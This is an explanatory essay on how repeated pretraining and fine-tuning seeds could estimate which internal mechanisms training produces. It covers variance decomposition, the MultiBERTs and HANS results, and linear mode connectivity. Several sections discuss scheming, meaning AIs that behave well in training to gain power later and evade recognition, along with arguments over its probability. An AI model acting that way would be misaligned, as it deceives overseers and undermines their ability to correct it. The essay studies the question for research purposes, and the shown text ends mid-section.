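# Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds as evidence about which mechanisms training produces

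## What is a training seed, and why would it bear on an AI's goals?

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and it is partly random because the weights start at random values and the training examples arrive in a random order. A computer generates this randomness from a single starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Training the same design on the same data with two different seeds produces two models that are usually about equally good at the task, but their weights differ throughout and their answers can differ on unfamiliar inputs.

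This variation is a nuisance to someone who only wants a reliable score and has to average it away, but it is also evidence about the training procedure. Researchers can compare several models that differ only in their seeds to see which features appear every time and which depend on chance. They couldn't tell this from a single model. Some hope to learn in this way what internal workings, and eventually what goals, a training procedure tends to produce. This is complicated by the fact that developers train a language model in stages, each with its own randomness.

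### The stages of training and their seeds

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of text, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would have improved the predictions, then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. For leading systems, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The resulting model, before any further training, is called the base model. It continues a text in keeping with how the text began and does not yet behave like an assistant.

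Fine-tuning is any further training of a base model on a narrower task or data set, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts by training the model to imitate example conversations. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more probable.

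The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the text. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the two separately by pairing each of ten sets of initial weights with each of ten data orders. A fine-tuning seed fixes less, because the weights start from the pretrained model. It sets the order of the examples and, if the task needs a new output layer (as sorting reviews does), the initial weights of that layer. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, post-trained base models from 75 pretraining runs, and their post-training seed set only the order of the examples. Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, since the model draws its words at random from the probabilities it computes, and only answers it happens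 to write can be rated. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning certain effective ways of cheating the scoring procedure, simply because they never tried them.

Even a fixed seed does not fully determine the trained model. Graphics processors carry out many additions at once, in an order that can vary, and rounding then makes the results differ in their last digits. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with exactly the same starting weights, and got a different model each time. So experimenters repeat the pretraining run, meaning one execution of pretraining, and the seed is the part of the run's randomness that they control.

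### Same answers, different rules

Two models can show the same behaviour, giving the same answers, but have different mechanisms, the internal computations that produce those answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a small example of this difference in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained networks to label strings of parentheses true or false. A network might learn a counting rule, under which a string is true if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. Or it might learn a nesting rule, under which the totals must match and the closing parentheses must never outnumber the opening ones, reading from left to right. Every training string was either true under both rules, like "(())", or false under both, like "()))", so a network could score perfectly on the training strings with either rule.

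The researchers then tested the networks on strings like "())(", in which the totals match but the nesting fails. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the training data contained no inputs of this kind. They ran it on 270 small networks, which covered 18 combinations of settings, each with five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on fresh strings of the familiar kind, but their results on the new kind varied widely. Sixty-six labeled every string true, as the counting rule requires, and 28 matched the nesting rule at least nine times in ten. Another 18 followed a crude shortcut and labeled a string true if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. The rest fell somewhere in between.

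The number of layers and the penalty on large weights had the most influence on which rule emerged, but seeds also mattered. With every other setting held constant, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could, in extreme cases, move a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. Initial weights and data order had about equal influence.

These networks have at most about 150,000 weights, and Li and colleagues made the training data ambiguous on purpose, so the proportions do not carry over to language models. The new strings also show which rule a network follows, but not the mechanism that produces it. Among the networks that leaned towards nesting, the researchers found internal components that tracked nesting in more than one way, and some of those components worked against the nesting rule. Two models that give the same answers on an out-of-distribution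 test may therefore still compute them differently.

### Scheming and the wish for a prior

People argue about the mechanisms behind good behaviour mostly because one possible mechanism would be dangerous. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked whether ordinary training methods would produce schemers, meaning AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer would have to understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the current training episode, and judge that good performance now will serve that goal. During training, it would look just like an AI that sincerely pursued what its developers wanted. Hubinger (2022) argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that because behaviour in training cannot distinguish the two, whether training produces a schemer depends on which of several equally well-fitting mechanisms gradient descent tends to find.

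The same point follows from Bayes' rule. After good training performance, the odds of a schemer against a sincere model equal the earlier odds multiplied by how much more likely a schemer is to perform that well. If both are equally likely to do so, the multiplier is one and the odds don't change. They then depend only on the prior over mechanisms, meaning how probable each mechanism is as the outcome of training, before anyone looks inside the trained model. (Writers in this literature also use "prior" in other senses, and switch between them.) The multiplier may well differ from one. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming takes could reduce a model's performance, which would count against schemers, but nobody expects training behaviour to decide the matter alone.

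Carlsmith puts the prior probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed and situationally aware AI, somewhat better than humans, that developers train by baseline methods on long real-world tasks. He describes the figure as a number from the gut, but it rests in good part on a counting argument. Many different long-term goals, such as making paperclips or staples for all time, would give an AI reason to do well in training for the sake of later power. An AI that does well without scheming needs a goal much closer to what the training rewards. On the strict version of this argument, training will select a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which scheming deserves substantial credence because there are many ways to end up with a schemer and no known reason why training would avoid them. A related argument is that if gradient descent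 favours simple solutions, the wide choice of scheming goals makes it more likely that one of them is simple. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small, because a capable model of either kind must already represent concepts like honesty and reward, so the schemer can be simpler only in which of those concepts steers it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument, including its hazy version. They parody it with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. By the logic of counting, the network should memorise its examples and fail on new sums, but real networks don't. They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility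 when there is no reason to favour any. The principle gives contradictory answers depending on how the possibilities are divided up. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Hubinger answered in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Suppose mechanisms were programs written by coin flips, one bit at a time. A class of programs that is pinned down by its first *k* bits then has probability 2^−k. A program that memorises takes more bits to specify than one that captures a general pattern, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise. Now suppose the simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits, while specifying that an objective is long-term takes *l* bits and specifying which long-term objective it is takes *b* more. The class of long-term objectives is more probable than the aligned objective whenever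 l < a, even if every particular long-term objective takes more bits than the aligned one (l + b > a). With invented values of a = 10 and l = 7, the class is eight times as probable.

The essay's side replied that there is no reason to expect reasoning about random programs to transfer to neural networks. That objection seems hard to answer, because the conclusion depends on l being smaller than a, and neither number has been measured on any trained network. A reader commenting on Mallen's post similarly objects that counting arguments are invalid until someone connects them to the biases of actual neural networks.

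Carlsmith, replying to the same essay, conceded much of this, accepting that counting is useful only when there is no better evidence. Someone who knows only that a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones will guess that a given diner went to a Chinese one, but will drop the guess on learning that the diner loves Mexican food. Direct evidence about what gradient descent favours would outweigh the count in the same way.

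Repeated training could provide that evidence if schemers could be recognised. Rather than counting goals in theory, one could train many models with different seeds and count how many develop each mechanism. If scheming arose independently in 25 percent of runs, there would be only about a 4 percent chance (0.75 to the eleventh power) that none of eleven runs produced it, so a fairly modest experiment could distinguish Carlsmith's figure from that of Belrose and Pope. But schemers behave well to avoid being recognised, so experimenters mostly count things that are easier to observe, such as which rule a network applies to a new string. The calculation also assumes that the outcome varies from run to run.

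### Path dependence and the price of a second run

Whether it varies is part of what Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call path dependence, which is how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training process. If path dependence is high, a small change such as a new seed can lead training to a different mechanism, and whatever forms early tends to persist. A 25 percent chance of scheming could then mean that one run in four produces scheming. If path dependence is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution, so scheming would appear in nearly every run or in nearly none, and the 25 percent would only express uncertainty about which. Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether properties like "deceptiveness" and "goal" would differ between runs with different seeds, and they leave the question open.

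There are examples on both sides. Hubinger borrows one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a network learns to tell two classes of objects apart when colour and shape always go together in the training data. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies by colour every time. The training data are as ambiguous as those for the parentheses, yet chance has no visible effect. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an identical set-up may learn its task in one run and almost nothing in another. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence overall but considered both possibilities open.

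Hebbar and Hubinger list eight properties under the term, including variance across seeds, the survival of early-formed circuits, and sensitivity to small differences in setup, such as those between two laboratories. They suspected but did not prove that these properties go together. Carlsmith declined to rely on the term because it combines properties that should be treated separately. Seeds bear directly on only one of the eight, the variance across runs. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) narrows the question to one that experiments can address, namely which parts of a network's final performance depend on its initial condition and where training erases that influence.

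Hardly anyone can run the full experiment on frontier models, the most capable of their day. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. Repeating those runs ten times would have used the whole year's budget. A developer therefore has one finished pretraining run of its best model, or at most a few, and cannot count outcomes across a hundred runs.

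Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it many times on one base model. But all the resulting models share whatever that base model learned in pretraining. If the mechanism of interest is already in place by then, every fine-tuning seed will give the same result, and the chance outcome of one pretraining run will look like a strong tendency of the training method. If fine-tuning itself shapes the mechanism, repeating it is very informative. Researchers can repeat both stages on small models, but large models may behave differently. Does repeating fine-tuning or repeating pretraining estimate the probability that people have in mind when they argue about the goals of frontier models?

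## What does each kind of seed sample from?

A fine-tuned model is the result of two random draws, the second starting from the outcome of the first. Pretraining draws a base model, b, out of all the base models that the same procedure could have produced. Fine-tuning then starts from b and ends with some mechanism m, which may differ from one fine-tuning run to the next. Let p(b) be the probability that pretraining produces b, and p(m | b) the probability that fine-tuning ends with m if it starts from b. The probability that the whole procedure ends with m is then an average over base models:

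p(m) = Σ p(b) × p(m | b), summed over every possible b.

Ten fine-tuning seeds on one base model b give ten draws from p(m | b), the distribution of mechanisms m for that base model. Ten pretraining seeds, each followed by one fine-tuning run, give ten draws from p(m), the distribution across base models. The two distributions are guaranteed to match only if all base models produce each mechanism at the same rate.

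Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made the same distinction in different words. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, a Google language model, mostly using the one copy that Google released. They argued that a finding about that copy, the artifact, may not hold for the procedure that made it. So they pretrained BERT 25 more times with different initial weights and data orders. They treat the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed as separate random draws, and they want to estimate the average result over pretraining seeds. Their statistical method needs only one fine-tuning per base model. A single fine-tuning of a newly pretrained base is already a fair draw from p(m), because both seeds vary.

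"The procedure" here means everything the experimenter holds fixed, including the network's design and the data recipe (how the pretraining text is chosen, filtered and mixed). New seeds vary only what is left to chance. If two companies filter their text differently, they have different p(b), and running more seeds on one company's recipe won't sample from the other's.

Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, gives the example of a survey of heights in a city. If someone measures ten people in each of ten families, the hundred heights carry less information than those of a hundred people picked at random, because relatives resemble each other, and the usual formula gives too small a margin of error. Models fine-tuned from one base are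 like members of one family. Jordan adds that whether this is a mistake depends on the scope of the question. Repeated measurements of a single mouse are good evidence about that mouse. Likewise, a hundred fine-tunings of one base model are good evidence about what fine-tuning does to that base, which may be all its developer needs to know.

### Three things called a prior

Arguments about scheming depend on a prior over mechanisms. In the two-stage picture, that prior is p(m), or p(m | b) if we take the base model as given. Writers also use "prior" for the behaviour of untrained networks and for the base model itself, and these meanings call for different experiments.

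A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function even before training, since it gives an output for every input. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) write P(f) for the probability that this function is f. P(f) varies greatly between functions, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. Neither kind of seed count estimates P(f). A pretraining seed does draw a set of initial weights, but the experimenter looks at the network only after training has changed them.

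Repeatedly drawing untrained networks can't give an estimate of P(f) for a trained language model, because nothing resembling one would ever turn up. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from the trained network. They estimate the volume of the region around its weights where its behaviour hardly changes, and from that how likely a random draw is to land there. One of their examples is a language model with 31 million weights.

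The second meaning is the probability of a function after training on a data set S. Strictly speaking this is closer to a posterior, since the data have already ruled out most functions. Mingard and colleagues compare two versions of it. In the Bayesian version, one keeps drawing random weights and throws away every network that gets any training example wrong. Bayes' rule then gives each surviving function the probability

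P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit the training data. The other version, P_SGD(f | S), is the probability that stochastic gradient descent, starting from random weights, ends at f. This is the one that repeated training measures, simply by counting how often each f appears.

To compare gradient descent with Bayesian sampling, Mingard and colleagues trained a small network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 training images and stopped each run once the network classified them all correctly. They identified a function by its answers on 100 further images, which allows about 10^30 functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. For the common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues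 concluded that the main preference for some functions over others is present before training starts, and that gradient descent mostly preserves it.

If this held for language models, one could reason about what training produces from the distribution of random networks, without training anything. It would also give some support for applying Hubinger's argument about randomly written programs to real networks, with the volume of weight space that leads to each kind of goal replacing program length. Hebbar and Hubinger write in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* that reasoning in terms of "priors and updates" works if path dependence is low. If it is high, some solutions are much easier for gradient descent to find than others, whatever their share of the initial distribution.

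The result is limited partly because Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Drawing random networks until some fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long. The agreement also weakened when they scrambled a fifth of the training labels. Gradient descent still found nearly all the functions that were probable under the Bayesian version, but it also found many improbable ones, and the functions that both methods found accounted for only 24 percent of its runs. Even perfect agreement would be evidence only about the networks' answers, not their mechanisms.

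Later work has tested the idea more directly, with mixed results. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, which was feasible only with very little data (at most 32 examples). Making the networks wider improved those trained by gradient descent but barely changed the randomly drawn ones, so gradient descent must add a bias of its own. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that randomly drawn networks that fit their training data generalize worse as they get wider and better as they get deeper.

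Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and a method from statistical physics that estimates how many such networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, their simplest network classified 58.7 percent of new images correctly when trained by gradient descent, and 28.5 percent when drawn at random from the networks that fit the training data. With 600 images, the figures were 88.5 and 75.0 percent. The gap shrank with more data in most comparisons, though in one of the six pairings of network and data set it grew again between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead in all six pairings, by 5 to 14 percentage points.

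The trend was measured in networks of at most 152,000 weights, so it is weak evidence that the gap vanishes in language models, which train on far more text. Equal accuracy also would not show that the two methods find the same functions.

How much of the initial distribution survives training also depends on the training settings. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* reports tests on image classifiers that varied the typical size of the initial weights. With plain gradient descent and small steps, networks that all fitted at least 99.5 percent of their training images scored from 58.6 to 85.0 percent on new ones, depending on that size. With Adam, the type of optimiser commonly used for language models, the spread was about 4 points, and a well-tuned version of plain gradient descent removed it entirely. So the first kind of prior may leave little trace in the second. However, these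 tests were about the typical size of the initial weights, and training could remove the effect of that size while still producing a different function for each seed.

The third meaning is the base model as the starting point for post-training. At the fine-tuning stage, everything pretraining did is contained in b. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park carried only the pretrained weights into fine-tuning and restarted even the optimiser's running averages. The outcome of pretraining thus becomes the prior for fine-tuning. This prior is specific to one base model, and it is the one people mean when they say that post-training "selects" among things the base model can already do.

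Fine-tuning seeds on one base model b estimate p(m | b), the probability that post-training that model produces mechanism m. Pretraining seeds without fine-tuning estimate how often pretraining on the given data produces each kind of base model. Estimating p(m), the probability for the whole procedure, requires fine-tuning the models from many pretraining seeds. An experimenter who fine-tunes one base model a hundred times and reports that "the prior on m is 1 percent" has measured p(m | b). Whether p(m) is also near 1 percent depends on how much the base models differ.

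### The between-base share

Suppose someone has a reliable test for m and scores each fine-tuned model 1 if it has m and 0 if it doesn't. The scores vary for two reasons. Some base models lead to m more often than others, and models from the same base can still turn out differently. The total variance of the scores is the sum of two parts:

σ_b² = the variance of p(m | b) from one base model to another

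σ_w² = the average over base models of p(m | b) × (1 − p(m | b)).

The between-base share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation and write as ρ (rho), is the first part as a fraction of the total:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

If ρ is 0, all base models give m at the same rate and only the fine-tuning seed makes a difference. If ρ is 1, the base model alone determines whether m appears, so every model fine-tuned from it has the same result. Kerry and Bland (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, describe ρ as the correlation between members of one group, here the scores of two models fine-tuned from the same base.

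Estimating ρ takes several base models, K of them, each fine-tuned at least twice. With n fine-tunings per base, one first takes the average score for each base. The variance of these averages is too large to serve as σ_b², because each average still contains some luck from fine-tuning, namely σ_w²/n. Analysis of variance handles this with a ratio, F, which is n times the variance of the base averages divided by the average variance within a base. The top of the ratio has an expected value of n × σ_b² + σ_w² and the bottom has σ_w². Subtracting 1 from F therefore leaves an estimate of n × σ_b²/σ_w², and a little algebra gives

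ρ ≈ (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n).

F alone is a poor guide to how much the bases matter, because it grows with n even if nothing about the models changes. Medical researchers use an equivalent formula to measure how alike patients of the same hospital are, for example in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)*. The formula applies unchanged to yes-or-no outcomes. When F is below 1, the estimate is negative, and *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* follows the usual practice of setting it to zero.

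Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen base models ten times each and got F = 28.9. The formula then gives ρ = 27.9/37.9 = 0.74, which matches the value they report. Seven other base models, picked to cover the whole range from best to worst, gave 0.90. Choosing extreme cases exaggerates the differences between bases, so the estimate is useful only if the bases are a random sample.

With ρ in hand one can work out how much a set of fine-tuned models is worth. The average score over n fine-tunings of one base has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/n. In terms of the total variance σ², that equals (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Averaging over K bases divides it by K. If all Kn models had been independent, the variance would have been σ²/(Kn), so the grouping has inflated it by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The Kn models are therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective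 sample size:

effective sample size = Kn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Even a small ρ can substantially reduce the effective sample size if the groups are large. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, work through a trial in which four doctors recruited 32 patients each. With ρ at 0.017, fairly typical for medical studies, the 128 patients provided as much information as 84 independent patients, and the trial's chance of detecting its target effect fell from 80 to 61 percent. Yang and Park's ρ is more than forty times as large. By the formula, their 430 fine-tuned models provide as much information as about 56 independent runs of the whole procedure.

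### One base in ten

An invented case shows how badly this can go with a single base model. Suppose that one base model in ten has picked up something in pretraining that makes m the usual outcome, so that 90 percent of its fine-tunings end with m. The other nine in ten give m in only 1 percent of fine-tunings. Then

p(m) = 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099,

or 9.9 percent. The two parts of the variance are

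σ_b² = 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.099)² + 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.099)² = 0.0713

σ_w² = 0.1 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0179,

which add up to 0.0892, and ρ is 0.0713/0.0892, or about 0.80.

If a laboratory fine-tunes one base model a hundred times, there is a 90% chance that the base is ordinary and m appears about once, and a 10% chance that the base is unusual and m appears about 90 times. The laboratory will almost never see about ten cases, the count that matches the true probability, because the chance of ten or more from an ordinary base is below one in a million. The effective sample size is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.80), or about 1.25, so a hundred fine-tunings give little more information than one run of the whole procedure. The standard error is the square root of 0.0892/1.25, about 0.27, which is nearly three times the probability the laboratory wants to estimate.

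The laboratory wouldn't notice any of this from its own results. If it treated its hundred models as independent draws from p(m), it would report either 1 percent with a standard error of 1 point or 90 percent with a standard error of 3 points. The true figure is about nine standard errors from the first estimate and 27 from the second. More fine-tunings would shrink the reported standard error but not correct the estimate, because with one base the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here, however large n is.

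A second laboratory pretrains twenty base models and fine-tunes each of them once. Each result is an independent draw with a 9.9 percent chance of m, so the effective sample size is 20 and the standard error is the square root of 0.0892/20, or about 0.067. This is a quarter of the first laboratory's standard error, with a fifth as many fine-tuned models. The estimate is still rough, and about one time in eight the twenty runs would include no case of m. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about a hundred pretraining runs.

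If one fine-tuned model has mechanism m, the chance that a second model fine-tuned from the same base also has it is 82 percent, while the chance for a model from a new base stays at 9.9 percent. Failing to find m in models from other pretraining runs therefore does not show that the first finding was a fluke of fine-tuning.

The same reasoning applies to the eleven training runs that would distinguish Carlsmith's 25 percent figure for scheming from Belrose and Pope's figure. If the runs are independent, eleven clean results should shift the odds between the two figures by a factor of about 23. But if scheming depends wholly on the base model and all eleven runs are fine-tunings of one base, Carlsmith's figure implies a 75 percent chance of eleven clean results. The odds then shift by a factor of only 1.3, because the ten extra fine-tunings add no evidence beyond the first.

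### When base models are alike

In the opposite case, every base model leads to m in 9.9 percent of its fine-tunings. The overall probability is the same as before, but σ_b² and ρ are both zero, so a hundred fine-tunings of a single base count as a hundred independent samples. About ten of them would show m, give or take three, which gives a standard error of 0.030 for the estimated probability. Twenty bases fine-tuned once each still give a standard error of 0.067, so the laboratory that did twenty pretraining runs gets the worse estimate.

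| Experiment | Standard error, one base in ten unusual (ρ ≈ 0.80) | Standard error, all bases alike (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 base, 100 fine-tunings | 0.27 | 0.030 |
| 20 bases, 1 fine-tuning each | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 20 bases, 5 fine-tunings each | 0.061 | 0.030 |

Fine-tuning seeds from one base model can be informative even if base models differ slightly. Suppose half of base models lead to mechanism m in 8 percent of fine-tunings and the other half in 11.8 percent. Then ρ is about 0.004, and a hundred fine-tunings of one base give about as much information as 71 independent runs. The limit for one base is 1/ρ, or about 247 independent runs, but few experiments of this kind would reach it. In this case, one base model and many fine-tuning seeds could answer most questions about how common m is.

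If m appears in every run of the whole procedure or in none, the variance is zero, so ρ is undefined. This is the extreme of low path dependence, and one run is then enough to tell whether m always or never appears.

A laboratory can't tell which case it is in from one base model, or from many bases with one fine-tuning each. In both examples, one would expect two cases of m among twenty single runs. Estimating ρ requires fine-tuning several bases repeatedly, and the estimate can still be misleading if there are few bases. If one base in ten is unusual, five randomly chosen bases will all be ordinary 59 percent of the time. In that case, fine-tuning each of them a hundred times would give F close to 1, an estimate of ρ close to zero, and apparently strong support for the conclusion that the pretraining seed doesn't matter.

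## Do models fine-tuned from one base all end up with similar mechanisms?

Some experiments on image classifiers suggest that models fine-tuned from one base end up with similar mechanisms, but experiments on language models mostly contradict this. If fine-tuning changed a base model only slightly, every fine-tuning seed would end with a mechanism close to what pretraining left in place. The probability p(m | b) that fine-tuning base b produces mechanism m would then be close to 0 or 1 for any m. Nearly all the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models far smaller than current ones, so they are better evidence about what can happen than about what usually happens now.

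### One low-loss region

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, started from an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it twice on each of several other kinds of images, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick line drawings, and compared the two runs. They also trained the same architecture from random weights twice on each kind.

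The two fine-tuned copies made similar mistakes and had similar weights. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, against 822 for the two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the similarity between the copies' internal representations was 0.82 in an early block of layers, where 1 means identical, against 0.01 for the networks trained from scratch. In the last block, the copies' similarity fell to 0.16. In every block, the copies resembled each other more than they resembled the base model, so fine-tuning had changed both in much the same direction.

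The main test was whether the two copies were linearly connected, meaning that one can move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without the model getting worse on the way. Call the two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B. For each number α between 0 and 1, one builds a new model with the weights

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B.

If some weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the halfway model. One then runs these in-between models on test examples without training them further, and records the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two original models:

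barrier = the maximum over α of L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

If two models each have a loss of 0.5 and the model with their averaged weights has a loss of 0.9, the barrier between them is at least 0.4. If there is no barrier, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, called a basin.

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually gives a bad one, because a network's output does not depend linearly on its weights. Neyshabur and colleagues found clear performance barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. They generally found none between fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, and some models in between were slightly better than either end. Two runs therefore ended up in the same region when they shared a pretrained starting point, but not when they shared a random one.

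### What a barrier implies about mechanisms

Two models in one basin need not work the same way. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) tries to connect sharing a basin with sharing mechanisms. It calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, two image classifiers would be similar if both ignored the background and depended on the object's shape. This definition is looser than one based on internal computation, because it covers only which properties of the input a model relies on.

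Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects their weights, even after reordering neurons. They allow for reordering because it can change a network's weights substantially without changing what the network computes. They proved the conjecture for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and tested it on larger image classifiers.

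Researchers added a small box to some of the training images, in a position that gave away the correct label, and the classifiers learned to rely on it. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on images without boxes. With small or moderate steps, the fine-tuned classifier usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. Large steps produced a loss barrier between the two, and the classifier's dependence on the box changed.

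In one comparison, the classifier was first trained on images of which 60 percent had boxes, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images. After that, it classified 76 percent of clean images correctly, but only 24 percent when they put boxes back in random positions. When they kept the box in its usual place and swapped the picture behind it, the classifier still gave the answer that matched the box 83 percent of the time. Fine-tuning improved its performance without removing the shortcut it had learned earlier.

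This supports the idea that fine-tuning stays near the base. However, the conjecture is only that a barrier implies different mechanisms, not that the absence of a barrier implies the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues describe exceptions, mainly theoretical, in which models that rely on different properties of the input are still linearly connected. So Neyshabur and colleagues' connected copies may well have shared a mechanism, but their connection doesn't prove it.

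### One BERT, a hundred fine-tunings

The best-known evidence against the idea that models fine-tuned from one base all end up with similar mechanisms comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned Google's released copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, changing only the fine-tuning seed. On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two models gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average.

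The researchers then tested the models on HANS, an out-of-distribution test that includes sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This is wrong for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the models scored from 0 to 66 percent, with an average of 19. On sentences with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" paired with "The doctors saw the manager", they scored from 4 to 76 percent, with an average of 41. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

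The models were reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories. None of the hundred models scored above 4 percent on passive sentences, where "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers. The fine-tuning seed affected how strongly a model relied on word overlap in some constructions, but never produced a model that could handle passives.

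Could the wide ranges be luck in the choice of test sentences? The machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate such luck from real differences between models. Even if all models are equally good, their scores on a finite test will vary because they get different examples wrong. If e_i is the share of models that get example i wrong, and the errors are independent, luck alone gives the scores a variance of

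(1/n²) × Σ e_i(1 − e_i), summed over the n test examples.

Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves an estimate of the real differences, apart from a correction factor very close to one.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases. For BERT-base, the smaller model, the standard deviation of the test scores was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated real standard deviation was only 0.21 points, so luck accounts for over 90 percent of the variance. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation was real. But BERT-large is known to be unstable in fine-tuning, and its runs' scores could differ by more than 15 points. Jordan cites earlier work finding that gentler training, such as starting with smaller steps, can reduce this instability. Some of BERT-large's spread therefore probably reflects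 runs that learned the task badly, rather than runs that learned it by a different mechanism.

Chance cannot explain how much the models' accuracy varied on HANS. If errors were independent, the standard deviation on a test of even a hundred sentences would be at most 5 points, but McCoy and colleagues measured 18 points on the sentences with prepositional phrases. Each model's errors were therefore correlated across sentences, as one would expect if some models relied on word overlap much more than others. Jordan also found larger differences on unfamiliar inputs among 1,000 image classifiers trained from scratch. The standard deviation due to real differences in accuracy, rather than chance, was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

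### Two regions for one base

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested every pair of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models for linear connectivity. For each pair, they measured the loss on 512 in-distribution examples at steps of one tenth along the straight line between the two models' weights.

Juneja and colleagues needed a more sensitive measure than the barrier. If the loss along a path runs 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, it never rises above the straight line between the losses at the two ends, so the barrier is zero, even though the loss rises by 0.2 between the two low points. They therefore used the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the path, which is 0.2 in this example.

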